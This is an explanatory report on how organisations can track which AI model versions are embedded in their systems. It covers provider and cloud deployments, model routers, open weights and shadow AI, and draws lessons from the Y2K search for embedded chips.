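# Can institutions keep track of where AI models are embedded? The evidence from Y2K, software inventories and AI registers

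## What it means to know where a model is

An AI model is one particular version of a trained system's parameters, or weights. People usually encounter a model embedded in something else, such as a word processor, a hospital's records software, a phone, or a script that an analyst wrote in an afternoon. It counts as embedded whether or not users can see it. The provider is the organisation that makes and supplies the model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work or products. An inventory is a deployer's record of its systems or components, with their owners and locations.

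A bank or a ministry may one day need to find out quickly which of its systems depend on a particular version of a model. The provider may have found a fault in it, a government may have banned it, or the provider may be about to switch it off, as providers routinely do. Foley & Lardner's *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, a law firm's guide for manufacturers, describes a similar case. A factory uses an AI tool to inspect parts. The supplier updates the model, and the tool begins to miss defects. The cause might be ordinary drift, corrupted training data, a tampered model file or an outside service that the supplier never mentioned. Without a record of the model, its data, its software and its updates, the factory may have no way to find out. If the fault is in the model, the factory also needs to know where else it uses that model.

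### How a model gets in

The simplest route is a direct call. A developer writes a program that sends text over a network to the provider, along with the name of a model and a key that identifies the account, and receives an answer. A model that runs on the provider's or a cloud company's machines in this way is a hosted model. Hosted models called directly are easy to inventory. *Model deprecations*, published by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains that customers can download a file of their usage broken down by key and model. A customer that knows which system holds which key can use the file to make a nearly complete list of where it uses these models in minutes. If five programs share a key, the file will not separate them.

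Many deployers buy the same models from a cloud company instead. Their programs usually call a "deployment", a label chosen by the customer, and the model version is set in the cloud account. *Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry* (Nagvekar, 2026) gives sample code in which the label might be "prod-gpt4o". Someone searching the source code would find that label but not the version, which they would have to look up in Microsoft's portal or by querying the account. The cloud company may also set its own retirement dates, as Amazon's Bedrock service does for Claude models. Anthropic advises customers of any cloud platform to check which dates apply to them and not to wait for an email.

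A model can also arrive as a feature of software that the organisation bought for another reason. From January 2026, Microsoft made Anthropic's models available by default to most commercial customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office programs, though the default was off in the European Union, the EFTA countries and the United Kingdom. In July it did something similar with models that OpenAI hosts itself. Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026) gave administrators until 24 July to refuse, after which the setting would turn on automatically. Microsoft also planned to offer GPT-5.6, the first of these models, through its own Azure service, which the setting does not cover, so GPT-5.6 could still be present in an organisation whose administrator had refused the OpenAI setting.

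What the customer can see in such a case varies. Copilot shows on screen when a Claude model is in use, and Microsoft publishes a list of the AI companies that may process customers' data on its behalf, with notices of changes for subscribers. That list identifies companies, not the model version in question. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) complained that audit detail was lacking when Copilot's Researcher agent used Anthropic's models. The supplier cannot always help either. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) reports that firms selling AI to governments said they often build on other companies' models and are unable, rather than unwilling, to get the details that an agency asks for.

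Downloaded weights are even harder to track. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the provider then has no log of its use and no way to switch it off. The user can also derive a new model from it by training it further, merging it with another, compressing it or training a new model on its outputs, and can give the result any name. An ordinary program normally declares the packages it needs, and tools can read those declarations. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) points out that models spread through chains of further training and through finished applications, where no such declarations exist.

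These routes can combine, as they did in Composer 2, a model that Cursor, the maker of a popular code editor, released in March 2026. Within two days it emerged that Composer 2 was a derived model, built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), this came out only after Kimi employees had looked into the model, and a Cursor co-founder called the omission "a miss". According to a statement from Moonshot, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Cursor accessed Kimi through a platform hosted by a third company, Fireworks AI. A customer who had recorded "Cursor, Composer 2" would have had a correct entry but would not have found the editor when searching for Kimi.

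Models also come with devices. Google's Chrome browser downloads a small model called Gemini Nano the first time code calls a built-in function that needs it, and Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025) says the browser downloads, updates and deletes the model automatically. TechRadar's *'The climate costs are insane'* reported that the file takes up 4 GB and that users who deleted it saw it return. Some Windows computers have a similar model called Phi Silica, and Microsoft's *KB5124880* announces a new version that Windows Update downloads and installs automatically. An organisation's list of equipment will normally include the laptop, and perhaps the browser, but not the model.

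Last, an employee may open a personal account with an AI service and paste work into it, which leaves no contract, invoice or administrator's setting to find. AI use that appears in no inventory is unrecorded use, often called "shadow AI" in the trade press. VentureBeat advises security teams to ask every department what it uses and to look for stray keys on its machines, which suggests that they have few other ways to find unrecorded use.

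### Why the version changes unseen

Even if a deployer has recorded every use of AI and the model behind each, the list can become inaccurate without anyone in the organisation changing anything.

Some model names are pointers that a company can redirect to a different model. Google redirects "gemini-flash-latest" at every new release, with two weeks' notice by email. According to Google's record of changes, the name moved to Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. Programs that used the name needed no edits on either day. Short names such as "sonnet" and "opus" in Anthropic's coding tool also follow the newest model. Even a name with a number in it can be redirected. When Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March 2026, the old name kept working and led to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On Anthropic's own service, requests to a retired model fail, which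 breaks the application but at least means that somebody notices.

Cloud resellers let customers choose how a deployed model's version is updated. Microsoft offers three settings for its standard deployments. The first moves the deployment to each new default version as it appears, the second moves it when the current version expires, and the third keeps the version fixed until its retirement, when the deployment stops working. Only the third setting keeps the version recorded in an inventory correct until somebody decides to change it. Microsoft gives customers at least two weeks' notice of a new default version for OpenAI's models. It emails retirement notices to the people who own or manage the cloud subscription, who may not be the people who run the application.

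Some software chooses a model separately for each request. Microsoft's model router reads the prompt, estimates which model in a pool will do best on it, and sends it there. By default, it redirects the request to another model if the chosen one is temporarily unavailable. Microsoft changed the pool in the summer of 2026. InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) lists four models that Microsoft removed, including DeepSeek-V3.1, and others that it added, including the GPT-5.6 family. Customers on the default configuration got the change without redeploying anything, but those who had restricted the pool to models of their choice did not get it. InfoQ quotes the cloud engineer Christos Panagiotidis, who warned that "the response schema may remain identical while the application's business outcome changes."

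For an application behind a router, "which model does it depend on?" can mean which models could answer the next request or which model answered a past one. The first depends on the pool of models the router can choose from. A deployer can answer the second from its logs if it recorded the model name included in every response. Microsoft urges customers to record that name, and a deployer that did not do so at the time cannot count on recovering it later.

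With purchased software, the supplier makes all these choices, and the customer may see only a new release number or nothing. Foley & Lardner therefore recommends contracts that require the supplier to notify the customer of material changes before they reach production, and to update its documents whenever it retrains the model or replaces a component.

### Purposes, products and versions

The term "AI inventory" may refer to a list of purposes, products or model versions. A use-case register lists purposes, such as "screening benefit claims for fraud", and need not name a model. A list of products might have the entry "claims software, release 8", along with the supplier's name. A list of model versions would give the exact version that the claims software calls. Bills of materials, the machine-readable lists of components that already exist for software, are an attempt to get this version-level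 information from suppliers. The AI bill of materials extends them to models, datasets and AI services.

None of these lists can replace the others. One purpose may need several products, one product may contain several models, and one model may be used in dozens of products. An institution could have a perfect register of purposes and still not know which ones would stop when a particular model version is withdrawn. It could also have a perfect list of versions without knowing that one of them helps decide who gets a benefit.

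Which list matters most depends on what the institution wants it for. In routine oversight, the institution checks whether a use is lawful, whether anyone has assessed it, whom it affects and who is responsible for it. The purpose and the owner are the most important things to record for this. The version often matters little, and an answer within a month or so is usually soon enough. The worst failure is to leave a consequential use unrecorded.

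Incident response runs the other way, from a model version to the products that contain it, then to the purposes they serve and the people who can switch them off. It needs an answer within hours or days, and it needs details that an overseer could do without. Nagvekar's minimum for a model inventory includes the application and how critical it is, where it runs, the model's name and version, the upgrade policy, a fallback and an owner. An investigator would also want the history, because the version in use today may not be the one that was running when the harm occurred. That history may be hard to provide. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, count versioning and traceability among the gaps that ordinary supply-chain tools leave open in AI, and argue that present systems cannot go back to an earlier working assembly.

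### Coverage, accuracy and time to answer

Three measures are enough to judge most inventories. Coverage is the share of real uses that the inventory contains. Accuracy is the share of its entries that are real and correctly described. Time to answer is the time between somebody asking where a model is and the organisation having a list it is willing to act on, including any checking and phone calls.

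In a hypothetical example, an organisation has 400 uses of AI. Its inventory has 320 entries, of which 280 are live and correct and 40 describe tools it has since abandoned. Coverage is 280/400, or 70%, and accuracy is 280/320, or 87.5%. The organisation can easily estimate accuracy by checking a sample of entries. Coverage is much harder to measure because the 120 missing uses are not on the list. An auditor has to search part of the organisation by other means and see how many of the uses found were already in the inventory.

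Suppose a provider withdraws a version on which 20 of the 400 uses depend. If the gaps in the inventory are random, it will list about 14 of those uses and miss 6, but the gaps are unlikely to be random. An inventory compiled from invoices, for example, might include every direct call and no personal accounts. The 70% would then be a poor guide to the share of any particular model's uses that the inventory lists.

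Inventories also go out of date. If 3% of the correct entries become wrong each month and nobody fixes them, only about 69% will still be correct after a year (0.97^12), so the 280 correct entries will have fallen to 194. With the same 400 uses and 320 entries, coverage by correct entries drops to about 49% and accuracy to 61%, and someone using the inventory would find fewer than 10 of the 20 affected uses.

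The 3% figure may be too high for a list of purposes, since an office that screens claims this year will probably screen them next year, but it looks low for a list of versions. Going by the dates in their names, six of the eight Claude versions that Anthropic retired in 2026 had lasted between 12 and 16 months. If versions last 14 months and a deployer's uses are spread evenly over that span, about one entry in 14, or 7%, goes out of date each month through retirement alone. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, so a deployer can plan for retirements in a way that it cannot for a fault discovered without warning.

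No single kind of evidence shows how well real organisations do on all three measures. The oldest evidence comes from the Y2K programmes, which searched embedded systems for date faults before 2000. Tests of bills of materials and audits of official AI registers mainly measure coverage and accuracy, while surveys and network scans estimate how much use goes unrecorded. Time to answer is best studied where an organisation has had to carry out a search, as the US military did when it had to remove Claude from its systems. Other evidence comes from experiments in fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its outputs or weights instead of its label, and from reports of incidents in which somebody had to trace a misbehaving model.

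## The historical record: how Y2K programmes found embedded systems

In the late 1990s governments and companies searched their equipment for a date fault known as the year 2000 (Y2K) problem. Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits and letting the computer assume the "19". Memory cost about a dollar a byte in the early 1960s, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, 1999). A program written this way reads 00 as 1900, so it calculates the seven years from July 1998 to July 2005 as minus 93 and treats a credit card that expires in 2000 as almost a century out of date. *The Year 2000 Problem* (Smith, Müller and Tilley, 1997) warned managers that many programs also lacked the rule that makes 2000 a leap year.

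The fault affected both business software, such as payroll and billing programs, and embedded systems. An embedded system is a device with a computer inside it that does one job, such as an infusion pump, a lift controller or a set of traffic lights. The search for embedded systems is the closer precedent for AI models, because owners had bought finished products and often did not know what was inside them.

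### Why chips were harder to find than software

Even business software was hard to inventory. Smith and colleagues estimated three to six months for a high-level inventory. Their interviews suggested that some organisations could not access up to 20% of their source code, the text that programmers write and can read. Some suppliers had gone out of business, and many organisations ran several versions of the same program at once. But where the source code was available, a tool could at least search it for dates.

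The owner of an embedded system rarely had any source code to search. *The millennium bug in embedded systems* (Boujarwah, 1999) notes that the maker had turned the program into machine instructions and stored them in a chip, generally permanently. In *A Primer on Embedded Systems*, Berger (1998) told engineers at electricity companies not to expect manufacturers to hand over their code. On some circuit boards the processor, memory and clock are separate parts joined by copper tracks, and an engineer can attach instruments to the tracks to watch the data move. But most embedded systems used microcontrollers, which put all these parts on a single piece of silicon, making the data difficult and sometimes impossible to observe.

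An inspector who opened a device to look for a clock chip could go wrong in two ways. The clock might be hidden inside a custom chip, so the device appeared to have none. Or the inspector might find a modern clock that kept four-digit years and pass the device, even though older software cut off the first two digits before anything else could use them. Berger's company examined a remote terminal unit, which power companies use to collect readings from distant equipment. The company's engineers knew the unit handled dates but could see no clock chip on the board. They replaced the processor with an instrument that imitates it and watched the unit use dates.

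Even a chip's manufacturer might not know whether it was safe. McCormick's *The Hidden Threat of Embedded Systems*, an undated article by a consultant, reports that the chip maker Lucent told a meeting of Y2K specialists that it could not say whether more than half of the chips it had shipped were safe. Customers had supplied their own code for Lucent to burn into the chips, and often only the customer who ordered a chip could say how it handled dates. That customer might be a company several steps up the supply chain from the factory or hospital that now owned the device.

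Even an owner who correctly recorded the maker, model and year of every device might not know which ones had the fault. The Senate Special Committee explained that one circuit board could hold 20 to 50 chips from various makers, and that a vendor might use a different mix of chips in devices with the same name, model number and year. McCormick mentions cases where two identical machines were assembled on the same date but only one could handle the year 2000. Similarly, the customer who wrote down "Cursor, Composer 2" could not tell from that record whether the product used Kimi.

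### Five phases, and the work of assessment

The US government organised its Y2K response in five phases, following a plan that officials drew up in 1996 with help from Air Force planners and the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research contractor. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published the plan as a guide in early 1997. *Strategic Management of Information and Communication Technology* (2007), a National Research Council study of the US Air Force's Y2K programme, gives this history in its opening chapter, *Background*.

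The first phase, awareness, meant persuading senior managers that they had a problem. In the second, assessment, an organisation found its systems and decided which ones mattered. Renovation meant converting, replacing or retiring the faulty systems, validation meant testing the results, and implementation meant putting the repaired systems into service. The GAO divided the phases into 52 processes, only two of which dealt with plans for continuing to operate if the repairs failed. A year later it published a separate guide to such plans, which opened with a warning that time was running out.

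Assessment is the phase that resembles an AI inventory. McCormick describes how to do it for embedded systems. Searchers start from the organisation's functions, such as laboratory toxicology, and suspect anything with an electrical component. For each piece of equipment, they record its function, manufacturer, exact model, date of manufacture and, where it matters, last inspection. They open unsealed devices and list the parts, especially if the device was custom-assembled. McCormick warns against treating all fax machines, for example, as a single entry, because hundreds of brands, models and versions were in use.

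An inventory of embedded systems could become very long. According to the Senate committee's figures, a hospital might have 8,000 to 10,000 medical devices. Staff at Scott Air Force Base in Illinois listed everything that could have a date problem, including traffic lights and the railway crossing outside the main gate, where they had to test whether the barriers would come down. One Air Force interviewee recalled that the first guidance, in August 1998, was to look at computer-type equipment, and that about three months later it changed to opening things up and looking for chips. Another estimated that there were a thousand times as many infrastructure items as information systems.

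The next step was to write to manufacturers and sort the devices into those believed safe, those known to be faulty and those in doubt. McCormick advised owners to test even devices that manufacturers called safe. The usual test was to take the equipment out of service, move its clock forward and see how it behaved. If nobody could set a future date, the owner needed a manual substitute or might have to shut the process down from 31 December 1999 to 2 January 2000.

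Berger sorted tests by how much the tester could see. With the source code and hardware designs, a tester could more or less determine whether a system had a fault, but owners almost never had them. With access to the circuit board, an engineer could connect a logic analyser, an instrument that records the signals passing between the processor and the other parts. The engineer set it to trigger whenever the software read the year from the clock, then checked whether the software also read the century. If it did not, that was fairly good evidence of a fault.

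Testers could often see only a system's inputs and outputs. Berger suggested dividing a large installation at its communication links and monitoring each link for dates. His company and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, were building a device called the Y2K Sniffer, which ordinary plant staff could plug into a data cable. It would record patterns such as "12-31-99" for an expert to review later. Berger admitted that the method could miss devices that used dates internally but never sent them out.

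The Sniffer is the closest thing in the Y2K record to fingerprinting, since it inferred what was inside a device from what came out of it. Y2K testers had a large advantage over anyone looking for a faulty AI model because they knew in advance which input would expose the fault. They also knew the date by which they had to finish.

### Ranking by consequence

Many organisations could not complete such a list in time. *Embedded '00's*, an article in the Indian trade publication Dataquest, called an inventory of everything an organisation owns impossible. It quoted the consultant Peter de Jager, who suggested listing all electronically controlled equipment and asking of each item, "if that fails, do I care?" If the answer was yes, the owner should work out the best way to restore it. De Jager called this pure logic and hardly a methodology.

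De Jager's rule still requires a list, but only of visible equipment, not the chips inside it. It first asks whether a failure would matter, which a building manager can answer for a lift without knowing anything about its processor. The expensive investigation can then be limited to the few devices whose failure would matter. In 1997, Smith and colleagues recommended much the same for business software. Organisations would convert critical systems whatever the cost, let unimportant ones fail if money ran out, and decide the cases in between by their value, the difficulty of the repair and the time left. They would also need a plan for working around every system left unrepaired.

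A decision by Lockheed Martin Information Systems illustrates the rule. The company found that a component in one of its products did not recognise 2000 as a leap year. The only effect would be a wrong date stamp on files created or changed on 29 February 2000. The data inside them would be correct, so the company decided to do nothing.

By early 1999 the Air Force had shifted the focus of its Y2K plan from systems to missions. Staff began with what the organisation had to be able to do and worked back to the technology it needed. This approach puts effort where a failure would matter, but it depends on people knowing which systems a mission relies on. An unrecorded dependency will be missing from both the inventory and the priority ranking.

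### Shared results and reluctant suppliers

Thousands of owners had bought the same equipment, so it made little sense for each of them to test it separately. EPRI ran a programme in which electricity companies shared what they learned about embedded systems. The Senate committee counted more than a hundred participating companies, which represented over 74% of the electric power consumed in North America. The United States had about 3,200 electric utilities, and the committee worried most about roughly a thousand small rural ones that might not have the resources for the work.

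Berger used the remote terminal unit to make the economic case for sharing test results. Taking one apart was expensive, but the utility had many identical units and could apply the result to all of them. Dataquest argued that nobody could test one typical system and extrapolate to others from the same manufacturer or installer. Each was right about some equipment, because a shared result holds only if the devices are the same, and the Senate committee's account of circuit boards shows that devices with the same model number could differ. Many medical device makers dealt with this by publishing the status of their products by serial number as well as model.

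The same point applies to AI, and the case for pooling is stronger in one respect. Copies of one model version have the same weights, so a fault that one deployer finds should be present wherever that version runs, although the surrounding software may hide it or make it worse. Each deployer would still have to know exactly which version it had.

Manufacturers had to supply information about medical devices before anyone could pool it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates the devices, wrote to 2,700 companies, and only 500 had replied after two letters. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for military veterans, asked 1,600 firms about devices it had bought. All but 233 had replied after three mailings, a response rate of about 85%, compared with 19% for the FDA. The FDA had no general power to make manufacturers report. Firms may have found a large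 customer harder to ignore, though the third mailing probably helped too. The replies to either agency were not necessarily accurate.

The device makers' trade association at first preferred manufacturers to deal with each customer separately, which would have meant answering the same question thousands of times. The Senate committee wanted the data in one place, on the FDA's website, and threatened a law to compel publication. On 23 September 1998 its vice-chairman, Christopher Dodd, put the names of companies that had not informed the FDA in the Congressional Record. By the committee's own account, the threat led manufacturers to send in their data.

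Fear of lawsuits kept other suppliers quiet, and companies had begun to have lawyers instead of engineers answer questions about Y2K. A member of the Y2K staff at Scott said that vendors "wouldn't say yes or no" about any product because they did not want to be liable. The base collected stacks of statements from manufacturers, but all of them ended with a disclaimer that the company did not promise the product would keep working.

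Congress tried to fix this with a disclosure act. Senator Robert Bennett introduced it at the White House's request on 30 July 1998, and it passed in early October. It protected organisations from liability for inaccurate statements about Y2K made in good faith. The idea was that an engineer's honest but uncertain answer is more useful to a customer than silence. But fear of liability was only one reason for silence. Companies also worried about losing ground to competitors, and some told Senate staff in private that they would rather pay a fine to the stock-market regulator than see their share price fall. In February 1999, more than four months later, the committee still described disclosure as poor, with few exceptions.

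### The US Air Force's list

The National Research Council's study shows what happened to an inventory inside one very large organisation, the Air Force. The Air Force's Y2K effort lasted more than five years and involved thousands of people at 108 bases. The researchers interviewed staff and held a workshop with managers in April 2000. This is better evidence of why people disagreed about the inventory than of how complete it was.

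The Air Force's Y2K work began locally. Staff at Cheyenne Mountain, a command centre, came across the date problem in 1993. Those responsible for a radar aircraft came across it in 1995, when only three people were working on the problem at Air Force level. Once headquarters took charge, each unit had to list its technology in the Air Force All Systems Inventory. The inventory had fields for each system's sponsor, owner and programme management office, and one interviewee said that people "sorted out who these were on their own".

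"Managing ICT Complexity", a chapter of the National Research Council's 2007 study, explains why it was hard to identify a system's owner. One unit might have paid for a system and developed it with an outside company, while several others used it and another supported it. Air Mobility Command, which runs the transport aircraft, argued for months with the Electronic Systems Center over who owned a piece of software. Ownership mattered because somebody had to certify that the system was safe.

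Central and local lists disagreed partly because each side could leave work to the other. At Yokota Air Base in Japan, staff regarded 70% of their systems as outside local control and concluded that 70% of the assessment was already done. They could not look inside one important command system, so they relied on the central office's assurance that it was safe. At Scott Air Force Base, an interviewee said that systems the base used but did not own appeared in the database but "aren't inventoried". These examples come from another chapter, *Aligning Organizational and ICT Strategies*.

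The central offices also didn't know everything that was running on the bases. They knew which versions of a program they had released, but some bases had never installed them and others had installed them wrongly. Units could also buy equipment with a government credit card and connect it to the network without normal approval. "We have no central way of knowing what's on the network," said one interviewee at Yokota. Staff had also written their own programs to meet local needs, often with unusual date formats. Air Mobility Command had to upgrade one such program just as the person who wrote it was about to retire. Personal AI accounts and scripts that only one analyst understands create similar gaps today.

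Reporting to several superiors added to the work. Air Mobility Command answered to three chains of command, which each wanted much the same data in a different format. A medical division received instructions from five units and estimated that about half of its Y2K effort went on dealing with overlapping guidance. A single shared record would have avoided much of this work, but no office had the authority to impose one on all the others.

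The Air Force also tried to rank its systems, from C1 for the most critical to C4 for the least. According to one interviewee, every unit at first described its systems as mission critical. When the Pentagon attached requirements and deadlines to that label, units dropped it from many systems. They restored it when it began to affect who got money from Congress. The ranking helped with a small group of top-priority systems that spanned the armed services. Staff treated almost all other systems alike, and one manager complained that a vital command system and a training CD had gone through the same process. De Jager's question only works if the person answering has nothing to gain from the answer, and anyone who attaches duties or money to a rating in an AI register should expect the ratings to change as a result.

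The rollover passed without widespread catastrophic failures. The Air Force had run its Y2K programme through a temporary office with temporary funding, and no permanent office was in place to take it over. An official who had worked there said nobody had arranged what would happen to the policies, funding and requirements when the office closed. The search had forced the owners of connected systems to talk to one another for the first time, but the National Research Council study found that much of the resulting knowledge was already being lost. One of its interviewees, who worked on information warfare, called the failure to build on the Y2K investment "a fundamental flaw".

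Some of the Air Force's Y2K work survived, including a central laboratory it had built up for testing software. Air Force managers wanted to require a certificate before any program could run on a base. But at the April 2000 workshop, less than four months after the deadline, managers could not agree on whether a policy of rescanning new software for date faults was still in force. One had received scan results for a program that was already two or three versions further on. When the manager's team offered the current version for scanning, they were told that the money had run out.

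### Self-reports and outside checks

Most information about Y2K readiness came from self-reports by organisations. In February 1999 the Senate committee concluded that self-reporting had produced unreliable assessments in most industries, and compared it to letting students grade their own tests. The committee based this on hearings, interviews and surveys that produced inconsistent answers. It did not calculate an error rate, which would have required inspecting a sample of organisations and comparing the results with their own reports.

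The clearest example is a survey of five large electric companies and five large oil and gas companies. All ten said that they would finish in time, but only two had completed their assessment, so most were predicting when they would finish without yet knowing how big the job was. None had finished its contingency plans or could give the status of its suppliers, and three could not say what share of their systems was critical. The sample is tiny, but these were among the largest firms in their industries.

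The agency that ran Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, also underestimated its repair work. It told the committee that it had recently discovered another 30 million lines of code that needed repair. Its workload had grown two and a half times since a briefing on 7 July 1998. Honest reports on the code it already knew about could not have revealed what it had missed.

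Outside checks took several forms. Blue Cross/Blue Shield, the largest Medicare contractor, assured the committee that it would be ready by December 1998, but a GAO report of February 1999 found continuing problems at all of its sites. Federal regulators rated 95% of banks, thrifts and credit unions satisfactory. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission planned detailed assessments at 12 of nearly 70 nuclear facilities and had completed six by the time of the committee's report, which urged it to cover every plant. Checking 12 sites could show whether self-reports were broadly trustworthy, but it could not find faults at the others.

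Publicity also put pressure on organisations. From September 1997 Representative Stephen Horn issued report cards on federal agencies, and the Defense Department got a C-minus on the first. One Air Force interviewee thought that Horn had probably done more than anyone to spur the work on. The Air Force's communications agency called in auditors three times, partly so that it could show it had done enough. Staff at Yokota credited an audit with making Y2K a problem for the whole operation rather than just the computer squadron.

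Independent technical tests were more informative, but they could not replace the people who knew the system. When a central Air Force group scanned Air Mobility Command's software, it found some real faults but also flagged code that was correct, such as two-digit years that programmers had kept on purpose, with a rule for working out the century. The command's staff had to spend time explaining their program to the testers. The staff also distrusted the Electronic Systems Center's certificates, because a scan of the code could not show how a program would behave when exchanging data with other systems.

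## The historical record: what the Y2K search missed and what it cost

Before 2000, nobody knew how many embedded chips existed or how many would fail. In 1998 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, put the number at up to 25 billion and cited experts who expected 1% to 3% to fail, or 250 to 750 million chips. The New York Review of Books put it at about 50 billion. The British government instead counted embedded systems, each of which can contain many chips. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), a lecture by an engineer who had led Deloitte's Y2K consulting, reports that the government put the number of systems worldwide in 1996 at about 7 billion. By the government's figures, about 5% of systems failed tests, rising to between 50% and 80% for the more sophisticated ones.

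### Forecasts and outcomes

Tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to a far lower rate. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts earlier projections at 2% to 3% and the rate predicted from those tests at 0.001%, or one chip in 100,000. Applied to the OECD's figure of 25 billion chips, that is 250,000. The committee did not say who had run the tests or on what equipment, and the new figure was still a prediction. It is therefore safer to conclude that the earlier forecasts were much too high than to rely on the exact ratio.

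Results from the food manufacturer Kraft show how much the fault rate depends on what is counted. Kraft tested 832 programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run machinery. According to figures Thomas quotes, 10% of them used dates, and 4% of those had a fault. About three controllers were therefore faulty, or 0.4% of the total. This is hundreds of times the Senate committee's rate for chips but well below the British figure for systems. Kraft still had to check all 832, because a faulty controller could leave food undercooked.

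Nunno (1999), in *The Year 2000 Computer Problem*, told Congress that most chips do not store or process dates. Even a chip with a two-digit clock might not fail. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a Commerce Department study (Brown and Campbell, 1999), gave the example of devices that use a clock only to measure elapsed time, by subtracting the start time from the end time. If a pump is running at midnight, its controller may subtract a time in 99 from a time in 00 and get an absurd interval. If the pump is off at midnight and starts later, both times fall in 00 and the answer is correct. Two identical pumps could therefore behave differently, depending on whether they were running at midnight.

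Many of the actual faults had little effect. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national programmes with United Nations support, reported that a "failure" in electricity or telecommunications equipment often produced incorrect management information but did not interrupt service. It complained that people too often forgot to ask "So what?" when they heard that a system was not ready.

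The rollover was consistent with the lower forecasts. The Senate committee knew of hundreds of computer problems after 1 January 2000, most of them quickly corrected and none seriously disruptive. Its list includes 800 slot machines in Delaware that shut down after reading the date as 1900. It also cites surveys in which about 5% of private firms in Britain had computer failures. But the committee could not verify each incident or be sure that Y2K had caused it, and organisations had no incentive to report their own incidents. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents on the Cooperation Center's website, although reliable news services had found many in those countries.

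### Why particular systems failed

A system could fail because nobody had found the fault, because somebody had found it but not fixed it, or because the repair went wrong. Published accounts often give too little detail to tell which.

The worst documented harm came from a fault in Pathlan, software that the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield used to estimate a pregnant woman's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Pathlan combined blood results with the woman's age, weight and length of pregnancy. Thomas says it had worked perfectly for a decade, but from January 2000 it calculated ages incorrectly. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reported that the hospital gave 150 incorrect results in the four months before anyone detected the error. The hospital told the women, most of them over 35, that their risk was low when it was high. Four gave birth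 to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others made late decisions to have abortions.

The newspaper blamed the hospital for failing to protect its software. Pathlan may have been missing from the hospital's inventory, or it may have been listed but wrongly passed. Thomas says nine hospitals used the system, while The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error* says no other British hospital used it for the same purpose. Both could be right. If so, a list of Pathlan's users would have shown where the danger was only if it also recorded what each hospital used it for.

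In December 1999, some new card terminals in Britain, made by Racal and supplied by HSBC, began to reject valid cards. They looked four working days ahead when processing a payment, so they had to handle dates in 2000 before the year began. Retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales. The card industry had been looking for a similar fault for years, and Visa had found that about 10% of card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999. That search seems to have missed the Racal fault. A terminal could presumably accept a card that expired in 2000 and still fail when its own processing date reached that year.

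In other cases the supplier had already fixed the fault, but the customer had not installed the repair. Some merchants charged customers twice because they had not installed a free upgrade to CyberCash's payment software. Neumann's *A Tale of Two Thousands* describes banks that repeated a charge every day until they installed an available fix. A small trucking firm in Portland lost access to all its accounting information for the same reason. In Kazakhstan, air conditioning and lifts in government buildings failed because they lacked the manufacturer's upgrades. An accurate inventory would have been especially useful in these cases, since the owner only had to match a product on the list to a notice from its supplier.

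Some owners knew about a risk and chose to accept it. In a survey that Brown and Campbell cite, about 10% of businesses planned to fix equipment with embedded chips only after it failed. Toronto abandoned a faulty bus timetable system instead of repairing it. Neither Thomas nor the Senate committee identifies a failure caused by a fault that an inspector had found and wrongly judged harmless. However, an organisation that made this mistake would have had little reason to publicise it.

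The Pentagon's most serious failure was in a system it had found, repaired and tested. On the evening of 31 December, a ground station lost the ability to process data from reconnaissance satellites. Deputy Secretary John Hamre explained at the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000) that staff could not test the whole repair because the station was always in use and had no spare. They tested it in segments, which all worked, but the system failed when they put the segments together. Inside Defense (2000) reported that intelligence officials blamed a faulty Y2K patch, and Neumann called the failure self-inflicted.

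Accounts of how long the outage lasted differ. Hamre said that a backup procedure was working within hours and that normal operations resumed on Sunday, 2 January. Inside Defense reported that early on 1 January the station could capture at most 70% of planned coverage on average. Deseret News' *Pentagon downplays Y2K satellite glitch* relayed a claim that the satellites were all but blind for nearly three days, but the Pentagon denied it. This was the only significant failure Hamre reported among the 2,101 mission-critical systems he counted. He credited the quick recovery to having the right people on duty.

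Y2K fixes also caused problems at other organisations. Ameritech, a telephone company, updated the software behind its Milwaukee directory to handle the year 2000, and the new version filled the government listings with errors. The company agreed to reprint them. An Australian utility replaced its systems and could no longer issue accurate bills or collect direct debits. It ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it. Brown and Campbell reported that, in some experts' experience, 5% to 10% of software was still defective after repair and extensive checks.

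Windowing, the repair that kept two-digit years and added a rule for the century, only postponed the fault. In Thomas's example, the program treats 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This was cheaper than rewriting every date, but the program would read 2020 as 1920. Connected systems with different cut-offs could also interpret the same two-digit year differently, long before 2020. In 2017 Thomas said that no one knew how many systems were still approaching the end of their window. An inventory that recorded only that a system had passed its Y2K check would not have shown when the repair would stop working.

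The Japanese nuclear incidents can't be sorted by cause, because the Senate committee does not say whether anyone had inspected or repaired the equipment beforehand. It lists a weather-monitoring fault at the Shika power plant, incorrect dates in a monitoring system at the Rokkashomura waste store, and faults in Tokyo Electric's data systems and detectors. Thomas includes 15 reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States, but his source was a news page that had since disappeared. The committee lists no reactor shutdowns in those countries, but does list a Ukrainian plant that lost 45% of its output.

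### What the search and repairs cost

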